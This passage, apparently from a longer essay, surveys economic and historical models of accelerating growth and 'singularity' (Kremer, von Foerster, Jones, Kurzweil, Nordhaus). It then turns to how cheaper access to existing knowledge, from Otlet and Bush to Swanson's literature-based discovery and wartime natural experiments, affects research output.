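In September 2026, Chan and colleagues judged that productivity gains from automated AI research had not reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion but were probably approaching it. Co-authors included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Their judgment helps identify which of the nine meanings of "singularity" fits the declarations AI executives made that year.

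Sam Altman agreed in July that the singularity had arrived, without defining it. If he meant an intelligence explosion (C in Sandberg's list), OpenAI's chief scientist endorsed the opposite view two months later. The emergence of superintelligence (D) fits no better, since no system had yet surpassed the best people in nearly every field. Self-improving technology (B) fits well. Chan and colleagues write that OpenAI reports using AI in practically all parts of the company, including to train and evaluate future models. Accelerating change (A) also fits, but it fits so many other decades that it makes the announcement less significant.

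Demis Hassabis spoke of the foothills of the singularity, which places the singularity itself in the future. His phrase is compatible with either A or B for the present, and with either C or D for what comes next.

Clark was the most explicit. His definition, a general acceleration of science and technology, is A. It treats B as the cause and includes a little of the prediction horizon (E), in that people struggle to keep up. In May he had still discussed AI that builds itself as something to prepare for. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that when asked whether such a world would need AI companies, he said they would steer the technology toward fields where progress is very hard, such as cancer research. Only a month after signing the paper with Chan, Clark told the IMF that the singularity had begun, so he can hardly have meant that the intelligence explosion had too.

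## Knowledge that produces more knowledge

Growth can feed on itself with only ordinary human minds doing the research, because knowledge is what economists call nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use it at once. Every farmer can copy the design of a plow, even though two farmers can't push the same plow at the same time. Working out the design takes the same effort whether ten people use it or ten million, so a larger population gets more out of each invention and has more people who might invent something. If their inventions then support a still larger population, growth speeds up.

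### Kremer's loop

The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, used this loop to explain a million years of population history. His simplest model assumes that everybody has the same small chance of inventing something, and that a typical invention improves technology by a certain percentage. With A for the level of technology and N for the number of people,

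dA/dt = bNA

where b is research productivity per person. Twice as many people improve technology twice as fast. It doesn't follow that populous countries get rich faster than small ones. Belgium has few people but uses inventions from everywhere, so N has to include everyone whose ideas can eventually reach everyone else.

Kremer drew on Thomas Malthus to model how technology affects population. Land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less food than the one before. Output is A × N^a, where A is technology, N is population and a is below 1, so output per person is A/N^(1 − a). Population rises when output per person is above subsistence and falls when it is below, so it settles where the two are equal. That makes N proportional to A^(1/(1 − a)). If a is about two-thirds, which Kremer thought reasonable, N rises with the cube of A, and a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more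 people.

In percentage terms, then, population grows 1/(1 − a) times as fast as technology, and technology grows at the rate bN. Multiplying the two gives

dN/dt = (b/(1 − a)) × N^2

This is the growth equation with a feedback exponent of p = 2. The exponent stays well above 1 under less generous assumptions. If each invention adds a fixed amount to A instead of a fixed percentage, p is still about 1.67.

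Kremer checked the prediction against estimates of world population from a million years ago to 1990. Annual growth was under 0.001% before 10,000 BC, about 0.04% from then until the year 1, and about 0.07% from the year 1 to 1600. By the 1960s it was around 2%. Over the whole series, annual growth rose by about half a percentage point for each additional billion people. When Kremer estimated the exponent p from the data, he got values between 1.9 and 2.4.

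Because the early figures are guesses from archaeology, Kremer also looked for a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island off from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the bigger regions should have advanced faster. By 1500 the Old World had almost 5 people per square kilometer, the Americas 0.36 and mainland Australia 0.026. Tasmania was about as densely settled as Australia, on better land, but its people had no boomerangs or spear-throwers and had forgotten how to make bone tools. The population of Flinders Island had died out. Kremer calculated a 1 in 24 chance that the four surviving regions would fall in this order by luck.

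Those odds are suggestive, but they come from a few regions that also differed in climate, crops and animals. When Kremer calibrated the model to the Old World, it predicted about a sixth of the actual population density in the Americas.

He had a stronger argument against the main rival explanation, that technology speeds up by itself and population follows. For that explanation to reproduce the historical curve, the growth rate of technology would have to rise with the cube of its level. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, so its growth rate should have risen about eightfold, but no increase close to that occurred.

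### Infinite population on November 13, 2026

Three electrical engineers at the University of Illinois had found the same pattern 33 years earlier, without the economics. Animals in a confined space compete, so their growth slows as their numbers rise. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, suggested that people might do the opposite, since they can communicate and join forces against nature. They collected 24 estimates of world population over roughly two thousand years and fitted this curve, where t is the year:

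N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The formula is equivalent to a growth equation with p = 2.01. Its denominator reaches zero at 2026.87, which is Friday, November 13, 2026, give or take five and a half years. That date would also be Heinz von Foerster's 115th birthday, and Kremer presumed the forecast was a joke.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
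| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2011 | about 12 | 7.0 |
| End of 2022 | about 46 | 8.0 |
| Mid-2026 | about 480 | 8.3 |

The figures up to 1990 are Kremer's, those for 2011 and 2022 come from Our World in Data (2022), and the last is a UN estimate in Rhein-Zeitung's *Weltbevölkerungstag*.

For three decades after publication, von Foerster's curve was, if anything, too low. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) quotes the economist Javier Birchenall, who found that the curve beat conventional projections in the 1960s and 1970s. But population growth had already peaked in the 1960s, at 2.3% a year, and it has been below 1% since 2019. In Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says of von Foerster, "He got the picture right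 just as that picture ceased to be right." Anyone judging the formula by its forecasts would have trusted it for about thirty years after the mechanism behind it began to fail.

Neither food nor land ran out. Kremer's fuller model limits how fast population can grow, so income per person starts to rise once technology improves faster than people can multiply. Extra income leads to more surviving children when incomes are low but fewer when they are high, partly because parents' time becomes more valuable and they spend more on educating each child. The average woman had four children in the mid-1970s and has about 2.2 now. In Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, the demographer Dalkhat Ediev adds another reason: much of the acceleration came from falling child mortality, which has little further to fall once few children die.

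It is less certain how far back the p = 2 pattern goes. Kremer found it throughout his data, but the physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, found it only after about 1700, with the singularity at 2030. In *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko attributes the change around 1700 to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. If so, energy caused some of the growth that Kremer attributed to the number of inventors. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* fitted economic output as well as population and put the singularity at 2052, give or take ten years. All these studies found that growth accelerated, but the singularity date shifts by decades with the choice of data, so it is not much use as a forecast.

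There is also a mathematical reason to expect such a curve to fail early. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives the curve as an approximation that holds only while the feedback is weak, and near the singularity the feedback is no longer weak.

### When ideas get harder to find

Richer people having fewer children broke the link from technology to population. The link from people to technology remained, and the economist Charles Jones worked out what it implies for growth. His equation is

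dA/dt = δL^λA^φ

Here L is the number of researchers and δ sets the general pace. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers add, as it did for AI research. The exponent φ measures how existing knowledge affects the search for more. If φ is positive, old discoveries help people make new ones. If it is negative, progress gets harder because the easy discoveries have already been made. Kremer's simplest model sets both exponents to 1.

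Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate of technology, δL^λ/A^(1 − φ). When φ is below 1, the bottom of this fraction rises as technology improves, so the top has to rise equally fast to keep growth steady. If the number of researchers grows at a rate n, the top grows at λn. The bottom grows at (1 − φ) times the growth rate of technology. Setting the two equal gives

long-run growth of technology = λn/(1 − φ)

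If λ = 1, φ = −2 and the number of researchers grows by 3% a year, technology improves by 3%/3 = 1% a year. The research workforce doubles every 23 years and technology every 69, so each doubling of technology takes three doublings of the workforce. If the workforce stopped growing, technology would keep improving, but the rate would fall from 1% to 0.25% a year over a century.

If a government doubled the number of researchers overnight, progress would speed up for a while and then return to its old rate, from a higher level. In the older models with φ = 1, the same policy would double the growth rate permanently. Jones rejected φ = 1 because those models implied that productivity growth should have risen after the war, when it had in fact stayed constant or fallen.

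The best-known measurements are in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They calculated research productivity by dividing the growth rate of a technology, or of a whole economy's productivity, by the research effort that went into it. In the United States, they found that research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity had fallen 41-fold. At that rate, the country has to double its research effort about every 13 years to keep its growth rate constant. The 18-fold fall in chip research productivity that Thorstad cited also comes from this paper.

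If λ is 1, their figures imply that φ is about −2 for the US economy but about 0.8 for chips, which went through far more doublings while research productivity fell. One proposed cause of falling research productivity is the burden of knowledge, the growing amount that people must learn before they can add to what is known.

Kremer had estimated a much more favorable φ of about 0.4, assuming that technology grew by 2% a year and population by 1%. Bloom and his co-authors instead counted research effort, which had grown by over 4% a year because a rising share of people went into research. Ideas don't look nearly as hard to find when progress is compared with population. But the share of people doing research can't rise forever, and once it stops rising, n can't be higher than population growth. The UN expects world population to peak in the mid-2080s. With only human researchers, Jones's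 equation then predicts that growth will keep slowing.

### Machines in the place of researchers

Nothing in the equation requires L to be people. Suppose machines do all the research, and their combined effort rises with the level of technology as A^m. Then dA/dt is proportional to A^(φ + λm), so the feedback exponent is

p = φ + λm

If machine research effort rises in proportion to technology, m = 1. With λ = 1 and φ = −2, p is then −1, and progress slows even with no human researchers to hold it back. With φ = 0.8, p is 1.8, and technology in the equation becomes infinite in finite time. The same machines could therefore set off an explosion in chip design but not in the economy as a whole.

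Software returns, r, are the ratio λ/(1 − φ) for one technology. The estimates for AI software were mostly between 1 and 2. The ratio for the whole US economy is about a third, because the economy's productivity also depends on building houses, treating patients and many other things that are hard to improve.

However, m can be larger than 1. Better technology makes the economy richer, and a richer economy can buy more machines as well as better ones. With φ = −2, m would need to be above 3.

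An early model of this kind, which Sandberg summarizes, shows how much depends on φ. In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, imagined that computer scientists started buying machines as capable as themselves. He assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every four years at first, and that the doubling time shrinks in proportion as the community of people and machines grows. If the community spends enough each year to buy as many machines, at the starting price, as it originally had people, growth becomes infinite in under five years. If it spends a hundredth of that, it still takes only about 21 years. These times are short because the model assumes φ = 1, the value Jones rejected, which means that twice as many researchers always halve the doubling time, however much they have already discovered.

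Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones studied the question more generally in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). They found conditions under which automated research would make growth rise without limit, or even reach infinity at a finite date. Under some of these conditions, people still do part of the work. They also gave the main reason to doubt this outcome, which is that growth may be limited by whatever is essential but hard to improve.

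Suppose an economy needs every task done in fixed proportions and machines do the automated ones at almost no cost. Output then depends on how many people are available for each remaining task. When engineers automate half of those tasks, the people who did them move to the other half, and output doubles. If every such halving takes 20 years, the economy grows by about 3.5% a year for as long as this continues. Making the machines a thousand times faster would not raise output, because the number of people per remaining task still limits it. Growth would speed up only if engineers automated the remaining tasks sooner.

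Fixed proportions are an extreme assumption, since people can often make do with more of one thing and less of another. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti used a milder version in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), where machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research. Growth accelerates in their model, but slowly. Output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would be without the acceleration, and only 19% higher by 2060. The result is better evidence of how tasks that resist automation limit growth than of when growth will accelerate, because the model is calibrated to the past, and AI could take over tasks much faster than earlier machines did.

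The economist Robin Hanson modeled an economy in which machines can do every task. According to Sandberg, the economy in this model doubles in months instead of years, even though technology improves no faster than before. The extra growth comes mostly from a faster-growing workforce, because factories can make machine workers as fast as employers want them, whereas people take two decades to grow up. Kremer's loop broke because population could not keep up with technology, and machines that could do everything people do would remove that limit. Wages would fall as the machines got cheaper, and whether people ended up richer would depend on how much of the capital they owned.

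### Kurzweil's accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, which he set out at length in 2001, is the most famous claim that knowledge speeds up its own growth. He argued that each stage of progress supplies the tools for the next. In his view, when one technology reaches its limits, as vacuum tubes did in computing, another replaces it and the overall trend continues. He expected this acceleration to lead to a singularity around 2045.

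Sandberg sets out the mathematics. The speed of computing, V, is proportional to the world's knowledge, W, and knowledge grows in proportion to V. Together these give ordinary exponential growth, with p = 1. Kurzweil then added that spending on computing, N, rises exponentially too:

dW/dt = cNW

The growth rate of knowledge is now cN, which grows exponentially. If knowledge grows by 2% a year at first and N doubles every ten years, the rate is 4% after ten years, 8% after twenty and 64% after fifty. This double exponential growth is extremely fast, but knowledge remains finite at every date.

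Sandberg objects that N grows independently of the rest of the model. If knowledge makes the world richer, some of the extra wealth should go into computing, so N should depend on W. If N were proportional to W, p would be 2, and even N proportional to W^0.1 would give a p of 1.1 and a finite-time singularity. Kurzweil knew about this possibility. In an exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, he said that a power above 1 was hard to justify in theory, and he kept the double exponential because infinite information seemed unlikely. Growth theorists have ruled out finite-time singularities for the same weak reason.

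In Moravec's equations, knowledge X follows a double exponential if it grows at a rate of (1 + log X) × X, but just squaring the logarithm produces a singularity. No historical record of "world knowledge" is good enough to tell these apart, and it isn't clear what units it would be measured in.

Kurzweil's evidence came partly from lists of turning points in cosmic, biological and human history. The forecaster Theodore Modis had collected the data and assumed that the sooner one event followed another, the more complexity the earlier event had added. He found that an S-shaped curve fitted the growth of complexity best. The present was about halfway up the curve, so change should soon begin to slow. Kurzweil replotted the same data and concluded that the rate of major shifts was doubling every decade. In 2006 Modis challenged Kurzweil's method, the independence of the lists and the whole assumption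 that technology is accelerating.

The two could disagree so completely because the lower part of an S-curve looks like an exponential. Until a quantity reaches a tenth of its ceiling, its growth rate is at least nine-tenths of the exponential rate. The curve's later shape depends mostly on the ceiling, which the early data barely constrain.

Modis was probably right about the slowdown in one sense, since no physical process can accelerate forever, but his S-curve is based on the same lists of events as Kurzweil's exponential. Both curves are therefore open to the same bias. People remember recent events better and list more of them, so history seems to speed up as it nears the compiler's own time. The evidence in this literature can also be weak. For example, the astronomer Gerald Hawkins used five data points to forecast that humanity's great mental shifts would converge on 2053.

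Writing in 2026 about von Foerster's curve, Birchenall gave the same warning about AI. He argued that present rates of progress may be real and important without implying endless acceleration.

### Looking for a singularity in the economy

Economic statistics are better evidence about a singularity than lists of turning points. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, which first appeared in 2015, the Yale economist William Nordhaus asked what those statistics would show if computing were about to set off runaway growth. The answer depends mainly on how easily information and computing can replace everything else used in production.

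Falling prices offer a way to tell how easily businesses can use computers in place of workers and other equipment. Suppose the price of computing halves. If substitution is easy, businesses will buy more than twice as much computing, and its share of their spending will rise. If computers are useful only alongside workers and other equipment, businesses will buy less than twice as much, and its share will fall. In that case computing can become almost free without transforming the economy. Nordhaus also looked for more direct signs of a transformation, such as accelerating productivity and a rising share of income going to the owners of capital.

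Most of the tests came out negative. Productivity growth was not accelerating, and capital's share of income had risen so slowly that any singularity would be many decades away. These tests are more useful than a list of impressive inventions because they can produce evidence against a singularity. But the data came from before AI systems could do much research, so the tests are better evidence against claims that computers had already started runaway growth than against a later start. They would also be slow to detect a change if machines were transforming research first and the rest of the economy only afterward.

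Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in a 2010 blog post, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, that the singularity had already happened. He identified it as the Industrial Revolution and said it was over by the end of 1918. In his account, technology had grown exponentially and unpredictably, overturned how people lived, worked and thought, and removed old limits of distance. Markets and bureaucracies were vast, inhuman systems for processing information, and they grew relentlessly, regardless of the effect on the people inside them.

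This is partly a joke at futurists' expense, but the growth figures give it some support. Hanson modeled the history of world output as a few periods of exponential growth, which Sandberg reports fit the data better than a single hyperbolic curve. Output doubled every 224,000 years among hunters, every 909 years among farmers, and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. No later change in the growth rate has been nearly as large as the shift to industry. A farmer in 1700 could hardly have predicted life in 1918 from his own experience, which roughly fits the singularity von Neumann described to Ulam.

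Vinge would have disagreed, because no superhuman mind was involved, unless a market counts as one. Shalizi's example shows that human affairs can change beyond recognition without meeting Vinge's condition, and that such a change need not keep accelerating. The industrial economy moved to a much higher growth rate and then stayed roughly there, as Jones's equation predicts while the number of researchers keeps growing.

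Kremer's loop does not explain why industrial growth started in Europe, since by his own figures China had more people in 1750 (225 million, compared with Europe's 140 million). The economic historian Joel Mokyr looks for the explanation in how easily people could learn what others already knew.

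## Cheaper and wider access to existing knowledge

A discovery is useless to people who have never heard of it, even if it costs nothing to copy. Other people already know much of what farmers, doctors and engineers need to know, but finding and using that knowledge takes time, money and skill. If these requirements fell far enough, a society might change a great deal without anyone becoming smarter.

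### Mokyr's account of the Industrial Revolution

Mokyr put the cost of accessing knowledge near the center of his explanation of industrial growth, especially in *The Gifts of Athena* (2002). In 2025 he received half of the Nobel prize in economics for identifying the conditions for sustained growth through technological progress.

He distinguishes knowledge of why things happen from knowledge of how to do them. Knowledge of why includes natural laws and simple regularities, such as which crops grow in which soil. Knowledge of how consists of instructions, such as recipes, which people can follow without knowing why they work. By 1809 the French confectioner Nicolas Appert could preserve food by sealing it in jars and boiling them, half a century before Louis Pasteur explained that microbes cause spoilage. Without that explanation, nobody could say which foods needed more heat or why a batch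 had gone bad, so canners improved the method by trial and error.

In Mokyr's account, people used most techniques before about 1800 without understanding why they worked, so bursts of invention soon ended. Inventors who know why something works can skip hopeless experiments, find faults and adapt the technique to other uses. Better techniques also produce better instruments, which reveal more about why things happen. Practical knowledge and explanatory knowledge then improve each other, but only if the person with the problem can reach the person with the explanation.

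Existing knowledge became much easier to access in eighteenth-century Europe. Encyclopedias, journals and public lectures multiplied, the post improved, and scholars increasingly wrote in everyday languages instead of Latin. Detailed engravings let a mechanic study a machine he had never seen. In *Human Capital and Industrialization* (2015), Mara Squicciarini and Nico Voigtländer used subscriptions to the French *Encyclopédie* to test whether this kind of knowledge helped cities grow. French cities with more subscribers per resident grew faster after 1750, but not before, while ordinary literacy did not predict growth. But people who buy a very expensive encyclopedia differ from their neighbors in other ways, so the study is better evidence for the importance of a technically curious elite than for the effect of the books themselves.

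Robert Allen's rival explanation, in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009), is based on prices. British labor was expensive and British coal was cheap, so machines that saved labor and burned coal became profitable in Britain before they did elsewhere. Allen calculated that a spinning jenny, an early machine for making yarn, earned its owner about 38% a year in Britain and 2.5% in France, but lost money in India. Even a French manufacturer who knew all about jennies would have had little reason to buy one.

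Morgan Kelly, Mokyr and Cormac Ó Gráda compared the two views across English counties in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (2023). Industry grew where wages had started out low and mechanical skills were high, and being close to coal explained little, which counts against Allen's view. Literacy also explained little, which counts against any version of Mokyr's theory that relies on cheap reading matter. A millwright who could build from a drawing had access to mechanical knowledge that a well-read clerk lacked. Mokyr was testing his own theory, and a comparison within England can't settle why Britain industrialized before France. Prices probably explain a good deal about which machines people wanted, while knowledge probably helps explain whether anyone could supply them and keep improving them.

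### Recording, finding and combining

Access is part of a loop. One person records a finding, another indexes it, and a reader retrieves it, combines it with other knowledge and records the result.

| Step | What cheaper access can do | Where it stalls |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Let many more people publish | Writing things down takes time, and people need a reason to do it |
| Indexing | Let machines catalog every new item | The index is complete and up to date |
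| Finding | Cut a search from weeks to seconds | Search time reaches zero, and everyone is already a reader |
| Combining | Put each new item beside all the earlier ones | People have to check which combinations are any good |

The gains from wider access and from better indexing and search are limited. If a fifth of a country's people can use a good library, opening one to everybody multiplies the number of potential readers by five, and no later reform can repeat that increase. A researcher who spends one day in five searching the literature gains at most a quarter more time for other research if searching becomes instant. Better search can also uncover work that would otherwise have stayed lost, and it's much harder to put a limit on that benefit.

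Combining findings is the step that might amplify itself. A thousand findings make about half a million pairs, and 2,000 make about two million, so doubling the record quadruples the number of pairs. If people could check every pair, and a fixed share of pairs led to something worth recording, the record would grow with a feedback exponent of p = 2, like Kremer's population. But a fixed number of readers can check only a limited number of pairs a year. If they choose pairs at random, they add to the record at a constant rate, with p = 0, however large it gets. Better search puts the promising pairs first, which raises g, the general pace. Once nearly every pair the readers check is a good one, better search can't raise g any further.

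Kremer's model gives access a bigger role, because the growth rate of technology depends on how many people can share ideas with one another. If ten equally large populations have had no contact, connecting them multiplies each one's rate of technological growth by ten, and in Kremer's simplest model the increase is permanent. This can happen only once, because afterward there are no separate populations left to connect. Wider access also has a side effect, which *A dynamic dialectic* points out: relieving a shortage of information tends to create an excess of it.

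### From index cards to hypertext

In 1895 Paul Otlet, a Belgian lawyer who turned to bibliography, and Henri La Fontaine began a card index of everything ever published. It eventually held more than ten million cards, which their staff arranged by subject using the Universal Decimal Classification, a numerical scheme that libraries still use. People could mail in a question and, for a fee, receive copies of the relevant cards. By 1912 the service was answering about 1,500 questions a year. Clerks did the searching, so each additional question took about as much work as the one before.

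Otlet also wanted to put each fact or argument from a book on its own card, so that readers could find it without first finding the book. In his *Traité de documentation* (1934), he imagined a desk with no books on it, only a screen and a telephone. The reader would call a distant archive, and the page would appear on the screen. The Belgian government closed his institute's premises that year.

The novelist H. G. Wells was more worried about politics. He argued in *World Brain* (1938) that the peacemakers at Versailles in 1919 had used only a tiny part of the political and economic wisdom already in people's heads. Franklin Roosevelt did ask experts for help, but found that they had nothing organized to give him. Wells compared specialists to jigsaw pieces. A hundred clerks would know roughly as much as one, but each added specialist would fill in more of the picture if somebody put the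 pieces together.

Wells therefore wanted a permanent organization of editors, in constant touch with every university and research institute, to collect, compare and summarize what was known. They would publish a standard encyclopedia of perhaps 20 to 40 volumes, revise it continually and draw textbooks from it. He thought the world's scattered knowledge, once organized and shared, would probably be enough to solve all the great difficulties of the age.

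Wells's own example suggests otherwise. He credited John Maynard Keynes with exposing the ignorance of the peacemakers, but Keynes had been at the conference as the British Treasury's representative and resigned in protest, so at least some of the missing knowledge was available there. Wells also believed that human brains were much alike and that most disagreements came from upbringing, vanity or the use of different words, so a good enough encyclopedia would resolve them. This overlooks people who understand each other but want different things. Roosevelt's case supports Wells better, because Roosevelt was willing to read but the material he needed was not available.

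Vannevar Bush, who had coordinated some six thousand American scientists during the Second World War, was thinking mainly of researchers when he wrote *As We May Think* (1945). He complained that the record of human experience was growing at an enormous rate while people still searched it with methods from the days of sailing ships. Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity, Bush wrote, had been lost for a generation because Mendel's paper never reached the few people able to understand and extend it.

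The remedy was the memex, which Bush described as an "enlarged intimate supplement" to its owner's memory. It was to be a desk holding all the owner's books, records and letters on microfilm. The owner could link any two items, so that one would call up the other, and could build long trails of these links. Bush imagined someone studying why the Turkish short bow had outperformed the English longbow in the Crusades. Years later the trail would still be there, and the owner could copy it into a friend's memex. Unlike an ordinary search, a trail saves the work of searching for the next person, along with what the search found. Nobody built the machine, but Ted Nelson, who coined the word "hypertext", developed the idea of trails. In *As We Will Think* (1972), he argued that a more general form of them could become the main way of publishing.

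In his 1987 essay *Hypertext Publishing and the Evolution of Knowledge*, K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his writing on nanotechnology, describes knowledge as evolving when people copy ideas, vary them, and drop the ones that don't survive criticism. This is slow in print because a refutation comes out months later in another journal, and readers of the original may never see it. In Drexler's system, links would run in both directions, so anyone reading a claim could immediately see the criticism attached to it, and software would help filter out worthless criticism. Breeden, who reviewed the essay, points to disputes such as acid rain and nuclear winter, where the experts work in different disciplines and seldom read each other's work. *The Open Society and Its Media* (Miller, 1994) similarly argues that a society's knowledge evolves in its media, and counts open media and open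 markets among the main reasons open societies had done better than communist ones.

Drexler's proposal differs from the others because the criticism it supports could keep growing. Otlet's project is finished once everyone can read everything, but there is no obvious point at which ideas have had all the criticism they could use. Drexler's proposal does need critics, though, and their time is scarce. The web arrived a few years later with cheap copies and almost instant retrieval, but its links run only one way, so a false claim can still appear on a page with no sign that anyone has answered it.

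### Is there an "information singularity"?

None of these four writers defined an "information singularity". Wells came closest in August 1937, when he wrote in an essay for the new *Encyclopédie Française* that the whole of human memory could probably soon be open to every individual. That describes nearly the same state as the information-access singularity. But this access can't grow to infinity, because the share of people who can read everything can't exceed 100%. Among Sandberg's nine meanings, it best fits a phase transition (F), but only if society works differently once everyone has access.

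Vinge counted better access as a gain in intelligence, though only a superhuman result would have satisfied him. In other writing about information, a black hole can represent nearly the opposite condition, in which language barriers, fees, secrecy and sheer quantity hide most existing information from any one reader.

### Fish oil and cold fingers

A person who can read everything still has to know what to look for. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, coined the phrase "undiscovered public knowledge" for what people miss as a result. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* describes it as published knowledge that goes unnoticed because researchers in separate fields are unaware of one another.

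Swanson's first example concerned Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold cuts off the blood supply to the fingers and toes. In 1986 there were about 2,000 articles on Raynaud's and about 1,000 on fish oil in the diet, and the two groups of researchers took almost no notice of each other. *EpiphaNet*, a paper on a search tool for biomedical discoveries, describes how he connected the two subjects. A few articles on Raynaud's reported that patients' blood was unusually viscous and their red blood cells less flexible. Other articles, which didn't mention Raynaud's, reported that fish oil made blood less viscous and red cells more flexible. Together, these findings suggest that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, but apparently nobody had published the idea. Swanson later found eleven such connections between magnesium and migraine.

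The reasoning produces only a hypothesis, because fish oil could easily thin the blood without relieving anyone's symptoms. In a small controlled trial in 1989, fish oil helped patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying cause but not those who had it because of another disease. Swanson was partly right, but finding that out required doctors to treat patients for several weeks.

The chain is also much easier to follow once somebody has pointed to fish oil. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* returned to Swanson's cases with a program that listed everything connected to Raynaud's through shared terms. When the list was ranked by the number of shared relationships, fish oil came 1,025th. Magnesium came 166th on the list for migraine, and a more elaborate statistical measure put both of them lower still. The lists mixed known connections with new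 ones, which makes the task look somewhat harder than it was, but a researcher who checked ten candidates a day would still have needed more than a hundred days to reach fish oil. Language models are much better at this kind of reading than a count of shared terms, and have since found forgotten proofs in mathematics. In medicine, a connection found this way still has to be tested in a trial.

### What happens when access changes

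Places with good libraries usually also have money, universities and talented people, so it is hard to tell what the libraries contribute. Four studies address this problem by finding or creating a change in access that affected some people but not other similar people.

In the first, access got worse. When the First World War began, journals from enemy countries arrived late or not at all, and conferences stopped or admitted only one side. After the war, Allied scientists organized a boycott of their German and Austrian colleagues. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) followed 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930. The share of citations going to recent enemy research fell by about 85%. Citations to enemy research from before the war didn't fall in the same way, so scientists were probably unaware of the new work and not just refusing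 to cite it.

They measured the effect on output by comparing fields that had depended on enemy research with fields that hadn't. Before the war, 32% of American biochemists' citations to leading research were to work from the countries that became the enemy, mainly Germany, compared with 6% for American biologists. After 1914 the biochemists published about a third fewer papers a year than they would have if they had kept pace with the biologists. Scientists in the cut-off fields also produced less work that earned Nobel nominations and introduced fewer scientific terms that later appeared in patents. Their relative output had still not recovered by 1930, some years after the boycott ended.

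Two further results complicate the ideal of everybody reading everything. Losing the top 1% of research did about twice as much damage as losing the top 3%, so a small part of the literature seems to matter far more than the rest. Scientists with above-average output lost 5 to 15 times as many papers as the others. Iaria and colleagues conclude that, now that copies are cheap, the main obstacle to access is identifying which of the millions of papers published each year are at the frontier.

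The war disrupted many other things, but the result holds after excluding chemists, who did the most weapons work, and adjusting for deaths and for fighting on a country's territory. Scientists also lost letters, visits and conversations, so the study can't show how much of the damage came from losing journals. The comparison with research from allied countries is also less clear, because dependence on that research came with a decline about half as large, and on the narrowest measure of the frontier the difference between the two declines could be due to chance.

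From 1942, during the Second World War, the American government let publishers reprint German-owned scientific books without the owners' permission. *Effects of Copyrights on Science* (Biasi and Moser, 2018) covers 334 of these books, all in chemistry or mathematics. Their prices fell by 25% on average, and some fell by much more. The price of Beilstein's handbook of organic chemistry dropped from $2,000 to $400, and the reprint's publisher sold more than 600 sets.

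Biasi and Moser compared citations by English-language authors with citations by authors writing in other languages, who gained little from American reprints. They also compared the reprinted books with Swiss books in the same fields, which stayed under copyright because Switzerland was neutral. Combining the two comparisons, they estimated that the program raised English-language citations to the reprinted books by 67%. By 1956 both rich and poor libraries held the reprints, while the Swiss books remained concentrated at Yale and Chicago. In the version published in 2021, they attribute the gain to scientists at less affluent institutions. That doesn't contradict the wartime finding about prolific scientists, since some very able people work in places with poor libraries. The effect was larger in mathematics than in chemistry, presumably because chemists need laboratories as well as books.

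The main weakness is that publishers chose which books to reprint, and they had a strong incentive to choose ones American scientists would soon want. Biasi and Moser matched the reprints with Swiss books that had similar citation records, but the matched sample includes only 39 of these. Citations to cheap books may also replace citations to expensive ones without any increase in research. Their other measures help answer this objection. Universities within 25 miles of a reprinted book produced 2.2 times as many mathematics doctorates a year as those farther away, and patents drawing on the books rose by 15%.

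Patents provide another test, because inventors have to publish how their inventions work. Before the internet, reading an American patent usually meant traveling to a library that had a copy. The patent office added libraries around the country between 1975 and 1997. *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation* (Furman, Nagler and Watzinger, 2021) found that local patenting rose by 8% to 20% after a library opened, compared with similar regions. Because a patent has the same legal force nationwide, this comparison separates the effect of reading patents from the effect of the monopoly they grant. Local inventors also drew more on ideas from distant places and other technologies.

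According to Furman and colleagues, the boost from the libraries disappeared once the internet came. One would expect this if access was the cause, because the internet gave every region the same access. For the same reason, comparing regions can't measure the internet's overall effect. The study also found more new businesses and jobs near the libraries, which would be unlikely if the libraries had only encouraged people to patent things they would have invented anyway.

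Only the fourth study was a randomized experiment. For *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia* (2017), Neil Thompson and Douglas Hanley had students write 43 articles on chemistry topics that Wikipedia lacked. In January 2015 they posted a randomly chosen half and withheld the rest. The wording of later papers in chemistry journals moved closer to that of the posted articles than to that of the withheld ones. They estimated that Wikipedia influenced about one word in every 300 in related papers, and that researchers with poor access to journals gained the most. Because the posted articles were chosen at random, the effect can't be explained by Wikipedia covering topics that were already becoming popular. But 43 articles is a small sample, and shared vocabulary doesn't show that researchers ran better experiments.

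### Asking instead of searching

AI assistants reduce the skill people need to access existing knowledge, which libraries and search engines mostly did not. They can translate a paper, explain its terms and answer a question from someone who doesn't know the right word to search for. People who get this help may not end up knowing much more.

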